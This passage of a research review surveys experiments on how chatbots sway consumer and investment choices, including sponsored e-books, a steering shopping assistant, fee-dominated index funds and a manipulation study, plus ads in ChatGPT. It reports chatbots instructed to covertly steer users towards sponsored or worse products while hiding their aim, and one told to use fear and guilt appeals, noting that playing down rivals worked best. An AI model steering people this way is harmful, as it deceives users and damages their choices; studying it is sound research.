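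The neutral chatbot barely did better than the search page, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness matters much more than the conversational format. Their results show that a chat window alone doesn't sell sponsored books. But no group saw the persuasive descriptions on an ordinary web page, so a shop that rewrote its descriptions to favour one book in five might have done nearly as well. In the British political experiments, a static message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

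The researchers found no significant differences between the five models. However, only about 80 people talked to each model in each version, so the experiment could have missed a 15-point difference between two models. The results therefore can't show whether the models that argue best about politics also sell best.

### Why was the effect so large?

Several features of the experiment made the readers easy to influence. The five books each reader saw all matched her request, so someone who asked for a cosy mystery would probably have enjoyed several of them. But books picked at random would get about a fifth of the choices even if every reader had a firm favourite among the five, so the search page's 22.4% doesn't prove that readers were indifferent.

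Most people also read a novel only once, so they don't have a usual one to buy again, unlike a household that buys the same margarine every week. Price did not deter participants either, because a $9 book cost them the same as a $3 one.

The chatbot also controlled much of what people learned about the alternatives. Voters have usually heard a lot about the candidates already, but a reader may know nothing about the other four novels except what the chatbot writes. The researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas online shoppers can usually do so.

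The experiment did not vary any of these features, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. But we can use the simple choice model from earlier to estimate how much prior preference alone might matter. Raising a share from 22.4% to 61.2% takes a push of about 1.7 on the model's scale. The table applies that push to some of the earlier examples.

| Who receives the push | Chance of choosing the promoted option before | After | Gain |
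|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in the book experiment | 22% | 61% | 39 pp |
| A household that buys two brands of water, for the one it likes less | 22% | 61% | 39 pp |
| A household with a favourite water, for one of ten brands it rarely buys | 2% | 10% | 8 pp |
| A voter who firmly prefers the other candidate | 2% | 9% | 7 pp |

If the model is roughly right, a chatbot this persuasive would gain only 8 points for a brand that the household rarely buys. The 39-point gain for books is therefore a poor guide to what the same chatbot could do for an obscure toothpaste among people with a regular brand. It might be a better guide for toothpaste buyers who switch between two or three brands.

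The push also seems to have been stronger than in politics. If we treat all the voters in the Polish runoff as alike, the largest effect there required a push of about 0.6. Those voters differed, and entrenched views could hide a stronger push, but the e-book readers probably differed in their tastes too. The calculation can't separate how persuasive the chatbot was from how much control it had over the information.

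### Are keen readers low-involvement buyers?

Salvi and colleagues accepted only people who read e-books on at least one or two days in a typical week, which excluded about 65% of those who answered the screening questions. Two thirds of those who took part read two or more books a month. The participants probably care more about books than most people care about toothpaste. They also expected to receive the book they chose, which makes them similar to the involved students in the razor experiment.

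The results suggest that people paid attention to the descriptions. When the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described it neutrally, only 26.8% of people chose it. Someone who didn't care which book they got would probably have taken the first one they saw. The chatbot's descriptions affected people's choices much more than the order of the books did.

On the other hand, even people who are deeply involved in reading can care little about which free book they choose, and this choice can't have mattered much to most participants. Half of them finished the whole experiment, including the questionnaires, within about 11 minutes, and most participants later gave up their book for a dollar.

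The experiment is therefore better evidence about weak preferences than about low involvement. Toothpaste buyers may also use a chatbot's advice differently. They know from experience whether their usual toothpaste works. Readers can't know whether they will like a novel until they start it, so they have to rely on descriptions, and may even enjoy them. Someone buying toothpaste might skip the chatbot's reasons and take the first brand listed. The order of the products would then matter more than it did for books, and persuasive writing would matter less.

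Salvi and colleagues tested only e-books and leave open whether their results extend to more expensive products or to more standardised ones.

### The book or a dollar

Choosing a free book costs nothing, so the researchers then offered each person $1 in place of the book. They had tried $2 in a pilot, and almost everyone took the cash. The share who kept the book shows roughly how many people valued it at more than $1.

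The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and that the experiment was about persuasion, and let everyone choose again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the sponsors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 pp |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 pp |
| Persuasive chatbot | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 pp |
| With label and warning | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 pp |
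| Hid its aim | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 pp |

About two thirds of people took the dollar at first, although the average book in the catalogue cost more than seven times as much. The same participants rated their likelihood of reading their chosen book in the next month above 4 out of 5 on average. As in the razor experiment, what people said about a product did not reliably show how much they wanted it.

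The researchers predicted that people who talked to a chatbot would keep their book more often than people who used the search page. They found no significant differences between any of the groups in how often people kept their book, although persuasion did change which book they chose.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created "genuine conviction". If the chatbots had merely pressured people into choosing books they didn't want, those people should have been more willing to take the money. They weren't, which is a good reason to think the chatbots did not push many people towards books they disliked.

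But readers who were nearly indifferent between the books would behave in the same way. Suppose a reader values each of the five books at 80 cents. A chatbot could determine which one she picks without making it worth more to her, and she would still take the dollar. If the chatbot had convinced readers like her that the sponsored book was special, they should have valued it more, and more of them should have kept it. The questionnaire results are consistent with this, since people were about as confident that their book suited them after talking to the persuasive chatbot (3.79 out of 5) as after using the search page (3.85).

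The experiment could have missed a real increase, though. Compared with the search page, the persuasive chatbot's effect on the share of people who kept their book could be anywhere from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 14. That share was higher in each of the three persuasive groups than in either the search-page group or the neutral-chatbot group. Combining the groups, 38.2% of people kept their book after a persuasive conversation, compared with 31.7% after using the search page or the neutral chatbot. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the researchers did not plan this comparison, and two of the three persuasive groups took part a few weeks later than everyone else. Persuasion may have made the books slightly more attractive, but it had a much larger effect on which ones people chose.

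The 5-point drop after people learned about the sponsors looks small partly because so few had kept their book. In the group with the ordinary persuasive chatbot, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book changed their minds and took the dollar, about one in six. In the search group, 10 of 133 did so, about one in thirteen. Some of the people who had kept their book had picked one without a sponsor, so they had less reason to reconsider. Among people who had picked a sponsored book, the share who changed their minds may therefore have been higher than one in six.

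### Redirecting a choice and creating demand

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between shifting demand and creating it. A chatbot shifts demand when it moves a customer to a different product, such as a more expensive version of what they came for. It creates demand when it gets them to buy something they would otherwise have gone without. For example, someone planning a weekend trip close to home might ask a chatbot for ideas and end up booking a flight to somewhere with better weather.

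The book experiment is much better evidence that chatbots can shift demand. Suppose we count every kept book as a sale and assume people were equally likely to keep sponsored and unsponsored books.

| Books kept per 100 people | Search page | Persuasive chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 7 | 23 | +16 |
| Not sponsored | 26 | 15 | −11 |
| All books | 33 | 38 | +5 |

The sponsors' sales would triple, mostly at the expense of other books, while the increase in total sales is too small to distinguish from chance. A publisher would pay a lot for that, but a shop that sells every publisher's books would gain little unless the publishers paid for the promotion.

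The petition chatbots had nearly the opposite effect. They mostly got people who already supported a cause to act on it, which resembles creating demand. A toothpaste company is more interested in changing which brand people choose, because they brush about as often whichever one they buy. In that respect, the book experiment is closer to selling toothpaste than the petitions are, even though toothpaste buyers have habits that readers of new novels lack.

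### Playing down the alternatives

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three language models check the book descriptions for eleven sales techniques. They counted a technique only if all three models agreed that the chatbot had used it. The models' judgements closely matched those of two human researchers on a sample of descriptions.

The ordinary persuasive chatbots gave sponsored books extravagant praise 96 percentage points more often than other books, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They expressed doubts about the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They seldom made claims that the catalogue clearly contradicted, such as inflating a book's rating.

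Playing down the alternatives best predicted whether people chose the sponsored book. People were about 21 points more likely to choose it when the chatbot expressed doubts about every other book than in otherwise similar conversations where it treated all the books alike. Flat descriptions of the other books were associated with a 19-point increase, and linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes with a 12-point increase.

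Extravagant praise had no significant association with success. However, the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, leaving hardly any conversations without praise to compare, so praise may still have helped.

The descriptions of sponsored books also scored lower on a measure of analytical language, whereas the chatbots that changed political opinions most gave the most facts. But the measure is based on the kinds of words in a text, not the number of facts, so a low-scoring description could still tell the reader a lot about a book.

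These results are all associations, because the chatbots chose their techniques in response to each person. A chatbot can more easily dismiss four of the five books when a reader has no idea what she wants, and that reader may also be easier to persuade. Researchers would have to assign the technique at random, as the petition researchers did with their eight strategies, to find out whether playing down the alternatives causes people to choose the sponsored book.

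If the technique works, it probably works best on unfamiliar products. A chatbot can make someone doubt a novel she has never heard of more easily than a toothpaste she has used for ten years.

### Labels and hidden promotion

Regulators often require advertisers to label ads. In the book experiment, people who received a warning and saw labels chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people who got neither. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 4. Everyone in the labelled group received both the warning and the labels, so the experiment can't show what either would do alone.

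Even with the warning and the labels, only 40% of people reported noticing any bias or promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly disclosed promotion didn't count as bias, although the question mentioned promotion as well as bias. People who noticed bias or promotion were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

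When people learned about the sponsors at the end, the labelled group gave up their books about as often as the other persuasion groups, even though they could already have known which books had sponsors. The final explanation described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have bothered people more than a small label did.

In politics, a warning that ChatGPT was biased towards one party made it less persuasive. But the two experiments tested different things, because that warning was about the chatbot's bias and the shopping labels were about particular books. The labels also appeared beside products the chatbot was recommending, and they might work better on advertisements shown separately from an assistant's answers.

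The chatbots that hid their aim were much less persuasive, but their bias was harder to notice. Of the people who used them, 14.6% reported bias, which is not statistically distinguishable from 11.7% with the search page and 10.7% with the neutral chatbot. In those last two groups, people who reported bias identified the sponsored books little better than chance, so about one person in ten may suspect promotion whatever they see.

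When the chatbots hid the promotion, the persuasion rate fell from 50% to 24%. They described the other books more fully and linked the sponsored ones to the reader's tastes about half as much. In the researchers' statistical model, these and similar changes accounted for more than half of the drop. A company might not think secrecy worth losing about half of the chatbot's influence, because only 22% of people noticed anything when the chatbot made no attempt to hide the promotion.

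### A choice between two products

An earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues gave people a simpler choice, between two products. Participants learned about both by talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then said which one they would buy. The researchers instructed the assistant to ask about participants' preferences and subtly steer them towards one product without lying, and varied which product it favoured. Nobody bought anything, so the results are about hypothetical purchases.

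About 36% of people would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. People also rated a product as 19% more attractive when the assistant favoured it. In the book experiment, persuasion had no visible effect on how well people thought their book suited them, but they were rating a book they had already chosen.

The 36% combines the effects of steering in both directions, like the gaps between opposing chatbots in the election experiments. If the two products were otherwise equally popular and the steering worked equally well both ways, the assistant raised its product's share from 50% to 68%. That is a push of about 0.75 on the choice model's scale. The book chatbots that hid their aim produced a push of about 0.87, so subtle steering had a similar effect in the two experiments. The openly persuasive book chatbot produced a push of 1.7, about twice as strong.

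The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the experiments used different products and models, and GPT-4 is much older. But the 2024 results at least suggest that influence of this size does not require a large catalogue or the latest models.

In the earlier experiment, about 61% of people thought the assistant was trying to influence them, compared with 15% for the book chatbots that hid their aim. Favouritism may be easier to see when there are only two products, or newer models may be better at hiding it. The steering had a stronger effect on people who missed it, but it still significantly changed the choices of those who noticed it.

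### Spending real money on clothes

Neither experiment required people to pay for what they chose. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) tested whether chatbots affect how much people spend when the money is theirs to keep. They randomly assigned participants to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

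In an article for the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal explain that each of the 265 participants received 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. People who used the customised chatbot spent on average over one euro more, or about 7% of the budget, than those who used ordinary search. In one conversation, the chatbot told someone looking for a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one might last longer and save money in the long run.

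The result suggests that a sales chatbot can still influence people when they bear the cost. It doesn't show that chatbots create demand, because everyone had a budget for one item and the researchers measured how much they spent on it. We also can't compare the extra euro with the 50% persuasion rate for books, because a few people might have bought much more expensive clothes, or many people might have spent slightly more.

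The groups were also small, with about 66 people each if they were equal in size. If spending typically varied by about 3 euros, the measured difference between two groups could be off by about a euro in either direction. We would need a larger experiment to tell whether the true effect is closer to 20 cents or 2 euros.

Zac and Gal found no meaningful differences between the groups in the Amazon ratings of what people bought, and concluded that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality. But ratings are a rough measure of quality, because buyers may expect less of a cheap T-shirt. An 8-euro shirt and a 12-euro shirt with the same rating may not be equally good.

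People who used the chatbots also reported less trust and found the task harder than those who used ordinary search, but they spent more. In the book experiment, however, people enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, rating the experience about 4.2 out of 5 with the ordinary persuasive chatbot and 3.8 with search. Chatbots influenced purchases in both experiments, so people apparently don't need to like or trust a chatbot for it to affect what they buy.

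ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending even without instructions to steer anyone, though less than the customised version did. Zac and Gal attribute the increases to slightly more positive language and to the brands people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour products that sell well, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. Zac and Gal did not vary the language and the brands separately, so they can't say how much each contributed.

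If chatbots also favour famous brands of toothpaste, an unknown brand would start at a disadvantage even with shoppers who have no favourite. Its maker would have to pay for promotion just to get the chatbot to mention it, while the chatbot might recommend the market leader for free.

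## Financial choices: high stakes without settled preferences

The readers in the book experiment had weak preferences, but they also had little to lose. People have more to lose when they invest, yet few already prefer a particular index fund (a fund that holds all the shares in a market index). Financial choices can therefore help to separate the effect of caring about a decision from the effect of already having a preference. If voters resist chatbots because politics matters to them, investors should resist too, but if voters resist because they have already made up their minds, investors should be much easier to persuade.

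### A choice with a right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice between two invented funds that tracked the same invented index. Each investor received 100 units of game money in each of six rounds, and decided at the start how much of it to put into a fund every round. Only then did the investor see what the funds charged:

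- Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value.

This looks like a trade-off, but for any given payment one fund is always better. If an investor pays in x units, the amount left after both fees, before any gains or losses on the index, is

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Gains and losses multiply both amounts equally, so they can't change which is larger.

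| Paid in each round | Left in fund A | Left in fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 | 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units, so A is better for anyone who pays in 66 or less and B for anyone who pays in 67 or more. Economists say the better fund dominates the other. The researchers could therefore count mistakes, whereas nobody can say whether a reader who took a sponsored novel made one, because tastes differ.

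### How many people followed the advice

One group of 300 investors chose without advice. Another 600 had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, before they chose. The software randomly picked which fund the chatbot would promote. Its instructions were to answer in at most three short sentences, steer people subtly towards that fund and never reveal its aim.

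The researchers presented the same chatbot to another 600 investors as a service from their bank. Other investors got advice from another participant, who earned a £2.50 commission for selling the assigned fund. These advisers were mostly lay people, but 200 investors talked to someone who said they worked as a financial adviser.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Persuasion rate | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it | Persuasion rate |
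|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | – | 36.3% | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65% | 65.6% | 46% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 72% | 64.8% | 45% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 45% | 51.2% | 23% |
| Professional | 82.2% | 51% | 61.6% | 40% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. But the persuasion rate was higher for the better fund, because only 36.3% of people needed convincing to choose it.

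These rates are similar to the 50% for sponsored books. The 21% in the Polish runoff came from comparing people who talked to opposing chatbots. The same comparison for the neutral chatbot here, 87.2% versus 34.4% choosing the better fund, gives a persuasion rate of 80%.

Comparing opposing chatbots also avoids a weakness in the experiment. Greubel and colleagues ran the groups on different days and did not randomly assign who received advice. The groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region, although adjusting for such differences changed the two main results only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points. The choice of which fund to promote was random, so the 80% does not depend on the adjustment.

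### Good advice and bad advice

If investors had checked the chatbot's arguments carefully, it should have been much less persuasive when it promoted the worse fund. The next table splits the neutral chatbot's results by fund.

| Investors | Fund promoted | Chose it without advice | Chose it after the chatbot promoted it | Gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 67 or more | B (better) | 87.7% | 95.0% | 7.3 pp | 59% |
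| Paid in 67 or more | A (worse) | 12.3% | 51.6% | 39.3 pp | 45% |
| Paid in 66 or less | A (better) | 28.1% | 74.4% | 46.3 pp | 64% |
| Paid in 66 or less | B (worse) | 71.9% | 84.2% | 12.3 pp | 44% |

Without advice, most people in both groups chose fund B, whether or not it was better for them. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a familiar rule and picked the fund with the lower management fee. So the investors did lean towards one fund, and nearly nine in ten of those who paid in larger amounts chose the better one. The chatbot still got about half of that group to choose the worse fund.

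The persuasion rate was about 45% for the worse fund and about 60% for the better one, regardless of how popular the fund was initially. We would see this pattern if a little under half of investors did what the chatbot recommended, and good arguments convinced some of the rest. But the rates for fund B are very rough because few people were left to convince. Even for fund A, the gap between 45% and 64% is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

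The simple choice model from earlier doesn't fit these results well. On its scale, the chatbot's push was about 2.0 for fund A but 1 or less for fund B, so no single value fits all four rows. If shoppers also let a chatbot decide, their leanings may protect them less than the model implies. But the investors had formed their leanings only moments before, from a table of fees, so long-standing habits might still protect shoppers.

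In the razor experiment, weak arguments made involved students like the product less. The investors may have been less careful than those students, or less able to judge. Fund A charges a third as much for each payment, but investors need some arithmetic to work out whether this makes up for the higher final fee. Shoppers don't need arithmetic to choose a toothpaste, but most can't judge whether an ingredient works either.

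### A few pence at stake

Although the subject was serious, participants had little money at stake in the decision. The researchers paid them £1 for every 400 units. At average returns, someone who paid in all 100 units each round lost about 22 units, or less than 6 pence, by choosing the worse fund. The largest average loss, for someone who paid in the minimum of 15 units, was about 9 pence. Participants earned £4.46 on average for about 14 minutes' work, including a fixed fee of £2.50.

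In the game, fund A left the person who paid in 100 units with 2.2% less than fund B did. The same mistake with a £100,000 pension would cost about £2,200. With that much to lose, people might check advice more carefully, or they might rely on it more because they were afraid of getting the decision wrong.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about highly involved people. The amount participants stood to lose was closer to what people risk when buying toothpaste than when choosing a pension. The experiment does show that a chatbot can easily influence a choice between unfamiliar options, even on a subject that sounds important.

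Investors paid some attention. The researchers excluded anyone who got the same question about the rules wrong twice, and people chose better when the gap between the funds was larger. But the most common number of messages to the chatbot was one, and very few people sent more than three. The British political conversations were much longer, but a few sentences were enough to change many of the investors' choices.

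### The bank's interest and the human advisers

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot than of a neutral one. They told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. The bank's chatbot was still about as persuasive as the neutral one. When it promoted the worse fund, its effect was 0.8 percentage points weaker than the neutral chatbot's, with an uncertainty range from about 7 points stronger to 9 points weaker.

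Investors did not know which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they could not tell whether the advice served them or the bank. A more specific warning might have worked better, although Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect from labels identifying the sponsored books.

The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than the lay advisers, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. British researchers had found that AI was more persuasive than humans on political attitudes and donations, and that advantage extended to this choice. The comparison with professionals is less clear, because those who promoted the worse fund did not differ significantly from the chatbots.

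Lay people may have struggled with the arithmetic. When the researchers asked the model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person, which could have helped the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper by Christoph Merkle in which people followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional.

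The transcripts do not settle the matter. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, and both mostly talked about fees. Conversations with a clear recommendation were about 35 percentage points more likely to succeed, but human advisers and the chatbot made clear recommendations about equally often.

Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, a difference that statistically accounted for most of AI's advantage in one analysis. However, the rating doesn't identify what made the chatbots' advice persuasive. The same model also wrote the chatbots' advice, though a model from another company gave similar results.

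### One design for finance, policy and health

The index-fund experiment did not include politics, so any comparison with voters has to cross two different designs. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to a direct comparison. These researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on three subjects with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person took part in one task:

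- In finance, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and could stake a small bonus on their strategy.
- In public policy, people rated their support for a national policy from 0 to 100. They could then sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a civic organisation.
- In health, people rated their preference between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then ask to see a health adviser, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

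Participants learned only at the end that the funds, organisations and supplements were invented. Each person either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot or read cards that argued for one side. One version of the chatbot had a secret goal but also had instructions not to deceive anyone. Another had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt.

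The table compares the cards with the version told not to deceive. "Changed sides" counts only people who began on the side opposite the one promoted. In finance, changing sides means moving most of the money to the other fund.

| Outcome | Subject | After the cards | After the chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Finance | 35.2% | 62.3% | +27.1 pp |
| Changed sides | Public policy | 31.5% | 45.7% | +14.2 pp |
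| Changed sides | Health | 46.3% | 40.7% | −5.6 pp |
| Committed money | Finance | 52.1% | 59.9% | +7.9 pp |
| Committed money | Public policy | 12.1% | 14.6% | +2.5 pp |
| Committed money | Health | 9.7% | 9.9% | +0.2 pp |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance, smaller ones in policy and the smallest in health. Its persuasion rate for changing sides, measured against the cards, was 42% in finance and 21% in policy. The differences in health and in donations to civic organisations were not statistically significant.

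The gap between finance and policy fits the idea that weak preferences are easier to change, since people are more likely to have views on a national policy than on an invented fund. But the researchers did not measure how strongly participants held their views, and the tasks differed in other ways.

The results for money are especially hard to compare. Donors give up the whole amount, while a staked bonus could double and at worst lost half its value, so it is not surprising that far more people committed money in finance. People could also stake the bonus on their own strategy after rejecting the chatbot's advice.

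### Differences in the cards

Akbulut and colleagues warn that the cards were more persuasive on some topics than on others, which affects how persuasive the chatbot seems by comparison. The health cards quoted reviews from people who had supposedly tried the supplements, the finance cards gave analysts' opinions, and the policy cards summarised arguments supposedly from a web search.

This matters most for people who already favoured the promoted side. The researchers counted how many of them moved at least half the remaining distance towards full support.

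| Subject | Strengthened their view after the cards | Strengthened their view after the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| Public policy | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Health | 57.7% | 50.0% |

The chatbot's advantage over the cards was again largest in finance, but this was because the finance cards failed. A smaller share of people strengthened their view after talking to the chatbot about finance than about either of the other subjects. The weak results in finance could have little to do with chatbots, because many people deliberately spread their money between funds and may not want to move more of it into one.

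However, the cards can't explain the whole pattern. More people changed sides after talking to the chatbot about finance (62.3%) than about policy (45.7%), even though the cards performed about equally well in both.

### Supplements and political opinions

The health task is the closest in the study to an ordinary purchase, because supplements are consumer products. Nobody could have bought these two before, so preferences for them should have been weak. Yet the chatbot did worse with them than with national policies, which suggests that weak preferences alone don't make people easy to persuade.

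One reason may be that Gemini made a weak case on health. People rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A chatbot selling toothpaste might face similar restrictions on medical claims but could talk freely about taste or price.

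The reviews may be another reason. Online shoppers often read reviews already, so a chatbot that does no better than a few reviews may add little to a shop's existing pages. In the book experiment, the chatbot was compared with a weaker alternative, a search page without descriptions written to promote the sponsored books.

Agreeing to pay for a trial supply also measures whether someone buys at all, not which product they prefer. The chatbot made almost no difference to this decision compared with the cards, and by a rough calculation its true effect was probably within about 3 percentage points of zero. Persuasion had no clear effect on whether people kept their e-book either. Neither result rules out a large effect on shoppers who have already decided to buy something.

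### The manipulative version

Because the researchers used the same two versions of the chatbot in every subject, they could also test whether the method that worked better in politics worked better elsewhere. In policy, the version with manipulative instructions used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but the two versions' effects did not differ significantly.

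In health, the manipulative version got 55.1% of people to change sides, compared with 40.7% for the other version. In finance, the figures were 65.1% and 62.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company that tested both versions only on political opinions would have missed the manipulative version's advantage in selling supplements.

This doesn't show that manipulation itself sells supplements. People also rated the manipulative health chatbot as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5), so its instructions may have made it less dull. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although the researchers did not assign individual techniques at random.

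Akbulut and colleagues found another gap between attitudes and actions when they compared countries. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to sign up or give money in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combined people who had read the cards with people who had talked to the chatbot, so they don't show that Indian participants were easier for a chatbot to persuade.

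No other published experiment appears to have used one chatbot and one design for both political and consumer choices. A better version of this test would use the same kind of cards for every subject, include products that people already buy, and ask people beforehand how strongly they hold their views.

### Pooling studies of different subjects

Combining separate studies is another way to compare subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and human persuaders were about equally effective, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (uncertainty range −0.05 to 0.09).

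Six of the 12 results were about politics, four about health, and two about other subjects (a quiz and propaganda). When Hölbling and colleagues looked at subject alone, they found no significant effect on how AI compared with humans. When they also allowed for the model and the type of conversation, AI did 0.22 standard deviations worse against humans in politics than in health. But that analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may reflect chance patterns in the data.

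None of the studies tested a consumer product, and adding some would not have solved the main problem, which is that the meta-analysis measured AI's advantage over humans rather than how much either persuaded people. If a chatbot and a human each persuaded 4% of voters and 40% of shoppers, AI's advantage would be zero in both cases. The meta-analysis would then find that the subject made no difference, even though persuasion worked ten times as well on shoppers.

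This also explains how AI could do better in health than in politics here but worse in health in the Google DeepMind study. The comparison here is with human persuaders, who could be poor at writing health messages. The Google DeepMind study compares AI with cards, and the reviews on those cards could have been very good.

The average is also out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the later experiments with debaters, fundraisers and lay financial advisers, newer models clearly outperformed people.

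## Recommendations and advertisements in assistants people already use

Nearly all the experiments on chatbots so far paid people to take part, and few let them look anything up elsewhere. Outside experiments, people choose whether to ask an assistant about toothpaste, and they can easily check a rival's website. Those conditions could shrink the effects, or increase them because people who ask for advice usually want to use it. The effects also depend a lot on what the companies that run assistants let advertisers do.

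### Where the advertisements appear

OpenAI first tested ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the Free and low-cost Go plans.

An ad normally sits below ChatGPT's answer, with a label, a picture, a headline and a short description. OpenAI picks it by auction, taking into account the subject of the conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats. OpenAI states in its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter the answers. Users have to take this on trust. Salvi, whose team ran the book experiment, argues in Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make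 you buy almost anything* that such trust is difficult without a structural separation and outside auditors who can inspect the model.

OpenAI is also testing two newer formats. One shows several pictures from a single advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image, then disappears when the image is ready. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced the other, the Sponsored Agent, in September. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a business's AI agent. The agents are labeled and stay separate from the user's original chat, and only selected American advertisers have access so far, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*.

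Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023, and Google has experimented with ads in its chatbots (Tang and Shin, 2026, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*). Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign in February 2026 promising that its assistant, Claude, would not have ads (Search Engine Journal).

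### Which experiments the formats resemble

The book experiment separated placing a product prominently from arguing for it, and the same distinction helps to sort these formats.

| Format | Closest experimental condition |
|---|---|
| Labelled ad below an answer | Sponsored book listed first but described neutrally (26.8% chose one, against 22.4% with search) |
| Sponsored Agent | Persuasive chatbot with a label and a warning (55.5%) |
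| Promotion inside the answer, which OpenAI rules out | Persuasive chatbot without a label (61.2%) |
| Unpaid recommendation in an answer | ChatGPT and Gemini without sales instructions, in the clothing experiment |
| Pictures during image generation | None; closer to a television advertisement |

The first comparison probably makes the ads look more effective than they are. The chatbot offered the sponsored book as one of five in reply to a request, whereas an ad comes after an answer that may already have recommended something else. But advertisers write their own headlines and can praise their products, and OpenAI offers them an optional feature that adapts the wording to the conversation.

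A Sponsored Agent can argue, answer objections and ask questions, so it is much more like the persuasive chatbots. But people talk to it only after clicking an ad, so they are probably interested already. In the book experiment, the technique most closely associated with success was playing down rival products. A toothpaste maker's agent has no list of rivals to play down, but a shop that sells many brands could use this technique.

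### Clicks and extra sales

OpenAI's reports to advertisers count views, clicks and conversions, according to its guide for businesses, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. A conversion is an action, such as a purchase, that follows a click on the ad within a set period, according to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*. Conversions can overstate or understate the sales an ad causes. Someone who was about to join WeightWatchers anyway may click its ad and join, which adds a conversion but no extra sale. A toothpaste ad may also lead someone who never clicks it to buy a tube in a shop two days later, and that sale isn't counted.

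Advertisers' success stories mostly lack a comparison group of similar people who saw no ad. For example, Jotform, which makes online forms, turned more than 10% of its clicks from ChatGPT into signups, according to OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*, but nobody can tell how many of those people would have signed up without the ad.

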